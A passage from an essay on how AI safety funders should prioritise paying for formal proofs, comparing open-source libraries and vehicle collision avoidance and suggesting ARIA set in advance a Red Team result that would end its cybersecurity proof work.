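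The case for spending safety money on open-source libraries varies more. Funders have good reason to pay for a proof of a library that helps isolate AI systems from the internet, or one that runs in thousands of hospitals and power stations, if its maintainers can't afford it. They usually don't for a library that draws charts, even if the proof would be easier.

Collision avoidance is the lowest priority for an AI safety funder, although it may save many lives. Vehicle makers have strong reasons to pay for it, and the proof covers only one well-understood kind of accident. A grant would make more sense for a general monitoring method that engineers could test first on the vehicle and then use on other machines.

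ARIA has already cancelled work it no longer expected to matter, in the spirit of the fourth question. Its 2026 thesis lists open questions but doesn't name a result that would end the work on cybersecurity. The Red Team's reports could supply one. For instance, ARIA could decide in advance that if attackers still get in through unverified parts after four cycles, it will stop funding new proofs and spend the money on securing those parts.
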